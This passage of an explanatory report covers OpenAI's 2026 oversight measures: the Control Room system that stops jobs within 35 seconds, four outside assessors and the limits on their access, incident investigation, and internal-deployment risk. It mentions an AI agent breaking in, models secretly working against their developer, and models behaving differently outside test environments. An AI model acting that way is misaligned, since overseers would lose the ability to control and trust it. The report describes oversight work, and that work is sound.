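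OpenAI also built a central way to stop a run, called Control Room, which it announced on 9 November. Control Room gives every research job an identification number, and the system that runs the models checks this number before producing any output. If a monitor or a researcher cancels a job, then within 35 seconds the model can no longer produce output for it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that uses agents needs an approved safety case, and that all requests are refused if Control Room itself fails.

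The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitor decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came before that decision. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* adds that Control Room does not prevent a model from trying something risky. It also cannot undo what an agent has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

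### Outside assessors

A company that writes and approves its own safety cases may be too easily convinced by them. In September Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI with access like an employee's, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe the terms:

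| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
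| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of the terms do protect the assessors' independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo's team of six will have four months, compared with the six days that METR and Redwood's researchers had.

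But this falls well short of an employee's access. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but says the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation, and whom OpenAI had recently fired, agree with him. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

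Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, and the fired researchers have their own dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support most of their complaints.

### Investigating the cause

When something goes wrong, AI developers can borrow much from computer security. NIST, the US standards agency, has long published guidance on handling security incidents, a field that grew up around teams like CERT. In outline, an organisation prepares, detects and analyses the incident, contains it and recovers, then studies what happened to prepare better. OpenAI's failures fit these steps well. On 5 July it contained the problem, but resumed testing two days later without having understood it. In September it detected the problem quickly but was slow to contain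 it.

Researchers can also rerun an AI agent under the same conditions to see whether it breaks in again, which they can't do with a human intruder. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports. It wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce what they did, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They could also search the training data for similar behaviour, or remove parts of the data to see what effect this has. METR suggests that narrower investigations could come first, to give the public the basic facts sooner.

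Governments have begun to pay attention to this earlier stage too. The UK's AI Security Institute said in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks were now emerging during development. It wants to help the industry agree on good practice, which might later become formal standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements.

### An earlier start to iterative deployment

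OpenAI still practices iterative deployment. It released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before it described its new reviews, and it expects to learn from each model how to handle the next. But it now treats training as a step that can harm outsiders and so needs its own evidence. It had already moved in this direction with the long-running model.

OpenAI now does part of what the critics asked for. A model has to pass a review before the company's own staff can use it, and a training run needs a written argument that it is safe. But the arguments are well short of proof, and OpenAI improves them after they fail, so it is still using trial and error. It is trying to make the trials smaller and to keep them where they can't hurt anyone else.

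Sealing off the training environment also creates a risk, because the model first gets live internet access when OpenAI's staff begin to use it. They may also then connect it to Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, as IT之家 notes. Everything OpenAI has learned about the model until then comes from an artificial environment, and the model may behave differently outside it. This makes the review before internal deployment especially important, and OpenAI conducts that review itself. In a second assessment early in 2027, Transluce hopes to examine how test results affect release decisions.
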